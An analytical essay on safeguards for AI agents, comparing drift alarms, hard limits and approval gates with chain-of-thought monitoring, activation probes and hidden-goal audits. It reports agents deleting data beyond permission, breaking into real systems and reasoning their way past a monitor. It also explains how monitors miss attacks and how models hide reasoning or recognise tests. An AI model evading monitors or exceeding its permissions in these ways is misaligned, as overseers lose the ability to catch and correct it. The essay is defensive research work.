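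The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose a tester runs each of 30 scenarios 100 times and sees no failures. If failures are random, the tester can conclude from the 3,000 runs that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But if the scenario determines whether the agent fails, as with an agent that always mistakes Windows junctions for folders, the tester has only 30 observations and can conclude only that the rate is below 10%. Adding new scenarios is therefore usually more useful than repeating old ones.

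The strength of a clean test record as evidence of safety also depends on whether the agent keeps anything from a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that split a dangerous task into steps and try each step separately. Suppose an agent fails all ten tries at each of four steps. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same 1% limit applies to only 10 attempts. An agent that finds a password and keeps it after a failed run is closer to the second case. Neither limit holds if a hidden factor makes many attempts succeed together.

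The tests must also resemble real use. Testers could have run the PocketOS agent many times without seeing a failure if its test files had not included a stray access token. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for deciding when to stop testing, based on the chance that the next input will cause a failure nobody has seen yet. Unlike the rule of three, it still works after some failures have occurred. But it assumes that testers draw each input independently from the same source, so it can't cover situations missing from that source. A new model version can also behave differently, which is why Princeton University recommends testing again at regular intervals.

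### How a drift alarm works

An agent's behavior can change during a job, after testing is over. A drift monitor compares the agent's recent behavior with a baseline from normal runs. It can track which tools the agent uses, how far it has departed from the usual path of successful runs, and whether it still follows its standing instructions.

The monitor in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) records the range of various statistics over 500-step windows in 20 normal episodes, then raises an alarm when a statistic leaves its range. These statistics set off alarms in 94% of failing cases and only 2.6% of unchanged episodes, but also in 71% of cases where the program was still working. The monitor therefore detected change well, but its alarms were a poor guide to whether the change did any harm. An alarm based only on the program's success rate caught fewer failures (65%) but went off in 10%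 of the working cases.

Gradual drift may never produce a single measurement that looks abnormal. The cumulative-sum alarm, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, deals with this by adding up small deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

Here yₜ is how many standard deviations the latest measurement lies above normal, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the size of the shift the operator wants to catch. The total S starts at 0 and can't go below it, so a long run of normal measurements can't offset later high ones. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold h.

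Suppose an agent normally makes about 20 unusual tool calls per 100 actions, with a standard deviation of 4. The operator sets k to 0.5 and h to 5, and the agent starts to drift in the third block of 100 actions.

| Block of 100 actions | Unusual calls | Standard deviations above normal | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
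| 5 | 28 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 26 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 28 | 2.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

A simple alarm that triggers when a single block reaches 32 unusual calls, three standard deviations above normal, would still not have gone off. The cumulative alarm has detected the drift, but it took 500 actions to do so.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on industrial quality control, compares the two kinds of alarm when both watch for rises and falls:

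| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Average wait with the simple alarm | Average wait with the cumulative alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 measurements | 465 measurements |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative alarm is much faster for small changes and slightly slower for large ones, so factories often run both.

Raising the threshold h reduces false alarms but delays detection. By a standard approximation, raising it from 5 to 8 would cut false alarms from one in 465 measurements to about one in 9,500, but the average wait to detect a one-standard-deviation change would grow from 10 measurements to 16. The higher threshold is worth using if six more blocks of drift would do little harm, but not if the agent could empty a bank account in that time.

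The chapter's figures assume that measurements are independent, but Lee found that one unusual tool call makes the next more likely. In the example, a link as strong as the one Lee measured would raise the standard deviation from 4 to about 5, so an alarm set for a standard deviation of 4 would go off too often. The pace of work also causes problems for monitors that let old evidence fade over a fixed time, because the gap between an agent's actions can vary by orders of magnitude (*Bistable by Construction*, 2026). With a ten-minute half-life, an action loses half its weight after 600 more actions if the agent acts every second, but after only one more if it acts every ten minutes. Measuring the half-life in actions instead of minutes avoids this.

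### Evidence of drift

Experiments have found that agents drift from their assigned goals, though newer ones resist it better. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured drift over more than 100,000 tokens. All the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and the environment pushed them toward other goals. They seemed to drift partly because they increasingly copied patterns in their own record as it grew.

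In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents told to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too. A company that hands half-finished work from a cheap model to a better one could therefore pass on the drift.

*Agent Drift* (2026) reports that in 847 simulated workflows, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. This figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, so it is a poor guide to how real agents behave.

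The best evidence concerns instructions lost when software summarizes an agent's long history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its history was summarized. Afterward, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Across the study's wider tests, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

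*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar result with seven models. The models never broke a rule that was still in the context window, but summarizing the context raised the violation rate to 30%. In 81 of these runs that Chen examined more closely, agents broke none of the rules that the summary had kept and 40% of those it had dropped. Summarizing increased violations far more for rules specific to an organization, such as a $100 spending limit, than for rules the models would follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. The plant's valve rule is also specific to an organization, so it is among the more vulnerable rules.

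Chen's software corrected this kind of drift by restoring the exact rule after every summary, which took only about 47 tokens and returned violations to zero. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction once after the summary, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions, possibly because the summary had already turned "suggest deletions" into "delete". Claude's break-ins also showed that a reminder can lose much of its effect within three turns, so important rules should be enforced by software as well as repeated.

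### How much an alarm catches

Alarms meant to detect agent failures miss many of them. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer through its screen. It caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, with a false-alarm rate of 6.6%. Stepping in after alarms rescued 23 of 70 failing runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tuned its monitor to produce no false alarms on one set of coding runs, where the monitor caught only 11.3% of failures.

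False alarms become a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 is heading for a serious failure and a monitor performs as well as CURA. In 10,000 runs, it would catch about four of the ten failures and raise about 660 false alarms. Staff who investigate more than 150 false alarms for every real one will probably stop investigating. Simple rules can raise even more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general-purpose monitoring rules flagged about 70% of attacks on agents but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

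Even a perfect drift alarm would not have saved PocketOS, because one command did the damage in about nine seconds. In the example above, one extra unusual call in a block of 100 actions would raise the measurement by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is less than the allowance k, so the running total wouldn't rise.

A faster monitor helps only if it finishes its check before the agent's action takes effect. *Cadence* (2026) points out that some monitors save time by checking an agent's work while the agent continues, so a severe mistake can become unrecoverable before the check is complete. The software has to hold a command for a deletion or a large payment until the check is done.

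### Redundant checkers

Several checkers can review a command before it runs. Suppose three checkers each give the wrong verdict 10% of the time, independently, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three checkers each make errors 10% of the time and their errors are independent, taking the majority answer lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If the three always make the same error, the rate stays at 10%. If half of each checker's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, the rate falls only to about 5.8%.

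Irreversible actions are safer if any one of several checkers can block them. Three independent checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous commands would all miss the same command only 0.1% of the time, but if half of their misses share a cause, that rises to about 5%. Letting any one checker block a command also stops more safe ones. If each of the three independently objects to 10% of safe commands, together they block 27%.

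Three copies of one model are a poor substitute for three different kinds of check. Using copies is like averaging answers in the "Hot Mess" experiment, which reduced scatter but left shared errors in place. A better combination might be a model that reviews the plan, a program that checks whether the target is a live system, and a person who knows the business.

### When everyone assumes someone else will check

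Adding agents can also make each one less careful. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five Claude models up to Mythos Preview. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

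Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how a single agent behaves, or from how the team did on another task.

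Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix any harm they found. Averaged across models, single agents beat teams by 24 points. The gap was only 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

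That analysis probably makes the explanation look stronger than it is. Most of the reduction came from whether an agent had tried to fix the harm, which is almost the same thing as the result. The AI model that labeled the agents' behavior also had access to how each run ended, though it had to quote evidence for its labels. In the news task, the same behaviors explained the gap less clearly.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were explicitly told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program, raised the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 percentage points. A written safety specification from the project manager raised it by 15 points, and using both raised it by 32. The combination was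 also the most reliable remedy in the news task, though it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6.

The experiment measured which priorities teams chose, not how often they made random mistakes, and it covered only Claude models. But the lesson probably applies to erratic agents too, because a reviewer that checks only its own part of the work won't notice when two changes that are safe separately are dangerous together. Someone has to check the whole system and have the authority to fix it.

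### Hard limits

Hard limits work whatever causes an agent's error, as long as the agent can't change them. The evidence for these limits comes mostly from accidents and ordinary engineering, because few experiments compare the same agents with and without them.

Narrow permissions are the most basic limit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists excessive access to tools as a cause of incidents, and cites an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An agent that only needs to read a database should have an account that can't write to it. The operator should also remove other passwords and tokens from anywhere the agent can read, because at PocketOS an agent used a token that nobody had meant to give it.

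Delaying an irreversible action can give people time to cancel it. If Railway had applied its website's 48-hour delay to the interface that the PocketOS agent used, Crane would have had two days to notice the deletion. Delays suit deletions and large transfers, but not a command to shut down an overheating reactor, which has to take effect at once.

Rate caps limit how much damage an agent can do before someone responds. The agent that deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes would have deleted only about 20 under a cap of ten deletions a minute. Caps also make slow alarms more useful. If an agent can spend at most $100 per action and a drift alarm takes 500 actions to sound, the agent can lose no more than $50,000 before the alarm. A single huge action can still get past a cap on the number of actions, so the operator has to limit the size of each action as well. Trading halts apply the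 same principle to a whole market.

Backups protect against errors that get past every other limit, but only if the agent can't reach them and somebody has tested them. PocketOS survived because Railway kept copies at another site. The Swedish television producers didn't discover that their backup system had failed until they needed it. A company can catch such a failure sooner by regularly restoring a backup to a spare machine and checking that the data is complete and recent. Princeton University considers ways to undo an agent's actions especially important when nobody reviews those actions first.

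An agent also needs a permitted way to give up on a task. Two of the Claude models that broke into real systems kept going partly because they had no working way to stop. A "can't finish" option is easy to add, but an agent may use it too often if nobody checks its reasons.

### Costs and the habit of approving everything

All these limits slow agents down, which is why people remove them. A developer who has to create a new token for every job will eventually create one that works for everything. Making tokens with narrow permissions the easiest kind to create, which they weren't on Railway, would probably do more good than another warning.

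Of the limits placed on agents, human approval is the most likely to fail through overuse. If a reviewer sees 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous request will arrive about once every 50 days, after thousands that were fine to approve. Asking reviewers to concentrate harder is unlikely to help for long.

Asking for approval less often, and only for irreversible actions, should help more. If about 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic's data suggest, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would send about eight requests, few enough for a person to read carefully. The other actions could run without approval inside narrow permissions and rate caps, with a backup in case one does damage.

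The software that carries out the agent's commands, rather than the agent, should decide which eight to ask about. The PocketOS agent, by its own account, had only guessed what its deletion would affect, so it might well have judged the command too minor to need approval. The software should require approval for every volume deletion and show the reviewer which systems currently use the volume.

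## Detecting deception and how the two sets of safeguards compare

Requiring approval before an agent deletes a storage volume protects the data whether the agent is confused or hostile. Drift alarms and repeated tests are less effective against a scheming agent, which may behave normally in every test and for most of its deployment. Developers who worry about scheming therefore look for deception directly. They read a model's chain of thought and internal activations, compare its behavior with and without signs that it is being monitored, and audit it for hidden goals.

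### Reading the chain of thought

The monitor is usually a second language model that reads the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions and flags whatever looks harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose as finding "the intent to misbehave". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that monitoring works only if an agent that has to think through a harmful act writes down something incriminating that the monitor can understand.

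When agents write down their plans, reading those plans is a powerful way to detect deception. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

Developers can rely on reading a model's reasoning less than they could a year ago. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement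 learning can give them more control over what they do write.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report similar results from UK AISI's tests, and say some changes came faster than they had expected. A Chinese news story on their work, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. Newer models were also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

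Those tests used mathematics and explicit instructions, so they don't show that any model hides its plans in ordinary use. But an innocent-looking chain of thought is now weaker evidence that a model is innocent.

### Reading activations

A probe looks for deception in a model's activations. Researchers record activations while a model processes honest and deceptive text, then find a weight w for each activation h that best separates the two. The probe's score for new text is

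score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

and an alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. In principle, a probe could catch a lie that the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on the records of agents running on Google's Gemini. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, meaning it would score a randomly chosen deceptive case higher than a randomly chosen honest one about 98% of the time. But it caught only 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%.

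Even a 2% false alarm rate per turn is high for an agent that works for many turns. If false alarms are independent, an honest agent has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of setting off at least one in 50 turns.

The researchers replayed Gemini's records through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The probes therefore measured how deceptive a record appeared from those activations, and may miss information that Gemini had but didn't write down.

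Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the best probe depends on the type of deception. A single universal probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type in hindsight improved it by 0.108. They advise organizations to choose a probe that matches the threat they are worried about. This is sensible, but hard to apply for a company that doesn't yet know whether it has a schemer.

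### Comparing watched and unwatched behavior

A schemer should behave worse when it thinks nobody is looking. To test for this, researchers give a model the same task many times and change only the signs that someone is monitoring it.

When misconduct is rare, comparing monitored and unmonitored behavior takes many runs. The scheming plant agent, for example, opens the valve in three out of a hundred unmonitored runs and never when monitored. A tester who tried a hundred runs of each kind would expect three failures, all in the unmonitored runs. But even if monitoring made no difference, three failures would all fall in the unmonitored runs by chance one time in eight. With five failures, the chance drops to one in 32, but the tester would need about 170 unmonitored runs to expect that many.

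The model also has to believe that nobody is watching. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognized simulations too often for them to trust the results.

Questioning a model is not a reliable substitute. In the same experiments, six of seven models frequently went ahead with attacks that, when asked separately, they said would harm real people. The apparent hypocrisy could simply mean that training a model to answer questions well doesn't fully carry over to long, difficult tasks.

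### Auditing for hidden goals

An auditor searches a model for a hidden goal without knowing in advance what the goal is. To measure how well this works, Conmy, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviors, such as secret loyalty to a country. They trained every model not to admit its behavior when asked. An AI investigator then examined the models with various tools. The most effective tools used other models to write a wide range of prompts for the model under investigation.

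The investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had acquired the behavior. Behaviors learned from invented documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and training the model more effectively not to confess made the audits even harder. Nobody knows which of these cases would most resemble a goal that emerged by accident in ordinary training.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a newer method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed the hidden behavior more than half the time when prompted with a known trigger. The screening was a reasonable way to get a clean test, but it left out weaker behaviors, and a schemer that acts in 3% of runs might be much harder to find.

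Evaluations of monitors have a similar problem, because developers usually have to invent the harmful behavior they test on, which makes a worse test than real misconduct. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated the examples.

### What monitors made of Claude's break-ins

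Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of Claude's break-ins. One, an offline monitor, reviews records after the fact using Claude Opus 4.8 and a second filter. It mainly looks for catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusual recklessness. Another, the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, judges each proposed action before it runs.

| Model | Offline monitor, with the reasoning | Offline monitor, without the reasoning | Actions the auto-mode classifier would have blocked |
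|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported | 55% |
| Research model | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model wrote about the harm | Flagged nothing | 7% |

Letting the offline monitor read Mythos 5's reasoning made it about fifty times less likely to flag an action. The reasoning described the environment as simulated, and on that basis the monitor judged that the attack was allowed.

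A monitor built to detect deceit looks for a difference between what an agent is doing and what it claims to be doing. Biased reasoning can remove that difference. If an agent has convinced itself that its target is fake, its reasoning will contain no plan to hurt anyone, and a monitor that checks for harmful intent will correctly find none. A better monitor would check whether the action is still safe if the agent is wrong about its situation.

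An agent may also not think about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other runs, a monitor checking the reasoning for signs that the model was aware of the harm would have found little.

Mythos 5 may not have been entirely sincere, since Anthropic found weak signs of unspoken doubts in its activations. But the monitor would have had the same trouble either way, because it could read only what the model wrote.

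Hiding the reasoning from monitors does not work in every case, because the research model's attack was detectable only from its reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that monitors did much worse when they saw only a model's actions. The "actions" in those experiments were final answers, some with little explanation, whereas Mythos 5 left a long trail of fake accounts and malicious uploads.

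The three incidents suggest using two monitors, one that reads the agent's reasoning and one that doesn't, and letting either raise an alarm. Together they would probably have flagged all three incidents. They would also raise more false alarms than either monitor alone, and Anthropic doesn't say how often its offline monitor flags harmless work.

The auto-mode results look better than they might seem, because an agent usually needs many actions to do serious harm. After three blocked actions in a row, Claude Code asks the user what to do. If each action has an independent chance p of being blocked, the average number of actions before this happens is

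(1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p)).

That comes to about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7, and 3,100 for the research model, whose whole run lasted about 1,300 actions. These figures are rough because real blocks probably come in clusters. In limited tests, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks the classifier blocked so little of the research model's work because the work looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow.

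Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are stricter. They flagged more than 40% of turns in all three incidents, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But they flag so much that Anthropic doesn't use them in security tests, where hacking is the assigned task.

### How the two sets of safeguards differ

The table compares what the safeguards against erratic agents and those against scheming can do when a company uses only one set.

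| Question | Safeguards against erratic agents | Safeguards against scheming |
|---|---|---|
| What do they assume? | Errors don't aim at the safeguards | The agent may behave well until it has a good opportunity |
| What evidence do they need? | Many runs, a record of normal behavior and counts of failures | Signs of intent, such as incriminating reasoning, suspicious activations or worse behavior when unwatched |
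| Do past tests predict future behavior? | Yes, if the tests resemble real use and the model hasn't changed | Only weakly, because the agent may recognize a test |
| Can copies of the model check each other? | Partly: they catch errors that vary, but not ones they share | Not safely, because copies may share the goal and protect each other |
| How fast must they act? | Before a single irreversible command runs, which may leave only seconds | Before the agent gains enough access to escape control, which may take many steps or just one |
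| How do they fail against the other threat? | A schemer passes the tests and sets off no drift alarm | A forgetful or biased agent shows no intent to deceive, so the monitor lets its mistake through |

The rows on testing and copies matter most for a company's budget. A million clean runs are good evidence that an erratic agent will rarely fail in similar conditions, but much weaker evidence that a schemer won't act once it gets access it has never had. A second copy of the same model is a cheap check on random slips, but guarding against scheming requires a person or a different model that the company has reason to trust.

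### Measures that help against both

Some measures, such as hard limits on what an agent can do, don't depend on why it goes wrong. After its own incident, UK AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes the institute made, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

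Live monitoring can also serve both purposes if it judges actions as well as motives. Since August, Anthropic has used a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An agent that has lost track of its limits would trigger it, as would one that deliberately tries to escape. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) similarly says that good monitoring should catch mistakes as well as unauthorized actions and strategies.

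These limits still protect less against a schemer than against an erratic agent. Suppose a company has blocked 99 of the 100 ways an agent could destroy its data. An erratic agent that stumbles into one of the 100 at random will do damage 1% of the time. A schemer that knows about the remaining gap can use it. Limits intended for both threats therefore need testing by someone who is trying to find the gaps.

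These measures delay work too. Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. In an earlier effort that began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests in August and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October.

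### Where the two aims conflict

Making an agent more reliable could make a misaligned one more dangerous. Suppose a scheming agent needs to complete 100 steps without a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its plan succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100). If its developer cuts the error rate to one in 1,000 steps, the plan succeeds 90% of the time. The same improvement would make accidents about ten times rarer. A more reliable schemer would also make fewer of the mistakes that might expose it.

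This is a real drawback, but it's a poor reason to keep agents unreliable. Companies will make them more reliable anyway, because customers pay for agents that finish long jobs. A safety team can avoid most of the conflict by spending its own money on safeguards outside the agent. A spending cap or an offsite backup makes accidents less harmful without making the agent better at carrying out a plan.

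The two sets of safeguards also call for different responses to an alarm. When a drift alarm reveals an ordinary mistake, the right response is usually to retrain the agent until it stops making that mistake. If a deception monitor catches an agent lying, the same retraining could teach it to lie less visibly. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train models on their chains of thought, but it found that some of its training runs had done so by accident. When Anthropic adapted its escape classifier for use in training, it changed the classifier to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

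Developers also have to decide how much to tell the agent about its safeguards. An honest but forgetful agent does better when it knows exactly which actions are off limits and why, but a scheming agent could use a full description of the monitoring to plan around it. A reasonable compromise is to tell the agent its limits and keep the details of the monitoring private.

The same reviewers may also have to handle both kinds of alarm, leaving less time for each. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use too long. A company that adds a deception monitor to a drift alarm without hiring more reviewers could catch less deception and less drift.

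### Dividing the effort under uncertainty

Suppose a company expects to lose $20 million a year to accidents by its agents. It also thinks there is a 2% chance that the agents are scheming, which would cost it $2 billion, for an expected loss of $40 million. It has three options that all cost the same:

- Hard limits would halve both losses and save $30 million.
- After that, a drift monitor that prevents 40% of the remaining accident losses would save $4 million.
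- A deception detector that prevents 30% of the remaining scheming losses would save $6 million.

The company should buy the limits first. It should then buy the detector if it thinks the chance of scheming is above about 1.3%, and the drift monitor if it thinks the chance is lower. These figures are invented, and hard limits might not halve the losses from a schemer. The first choice is fairly robust to changes in these assumptions, but the second depends on the chance of scheming, which nobody can currently estimate to within a factor of ten.

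People who put scheming first would say this kind of calculation understates the danger. Accidents tend to be visible, and the companies that suffer them have a reason to pay for repairs. A schemer may give no useful warning before it has enough access to do irreversible harm, so someone has to develop detection methods before there is a clear case to test them on. METR started from deliberate misbehavior when it assessed the risk of rogue deployments at four AI companies. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report models three catastrophic threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Ordinary unreliability is not one of the three, though Bengio and colleagues give it its own section alongside loss of control.

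The point about warning is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to every accident. A company can't learn from an accident that destroys it, and a flawed safety study may cause no visible trouble until a dangerous model is already in use.

Those who put accidents first can point out that the deleted databases and the misreported research required no hidden goal, and that Anthropic found none behind Claude's break-ins. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. This is some evidence against widespread scheming, but the models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, which are now old, and a capable schemer would try to hide its sabotage. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents also makes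 it harder to treat all misconduct as accidental.

After the hard limits are paid for, the best way to divide the remaining money probably depends on who is spending it. A utility, bank or laboratory that rents a model usually can't read its activations, and may not see its full reasoning either. Its money is better spent on restoring rules after each summary, testing backups and checking for drift. AI developers should pay for most of the work on deception, because they have the activations, the reasoning and the training records. Their own agents may also have access to the systems where a schemer could do the most damage, such as the code that trains and monitors the next model.

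Both groups should fund reruns of failures under changed conditions, which is the cheapest way to find out which threat they face. If restoring a forgotten rule stops an agent from deleting databases, the developer should spend any additional money on reliability. If the agent keeps deleting them, mainly when it thinks nobody is watching, the developer should take away its access and move money to detecting deception.
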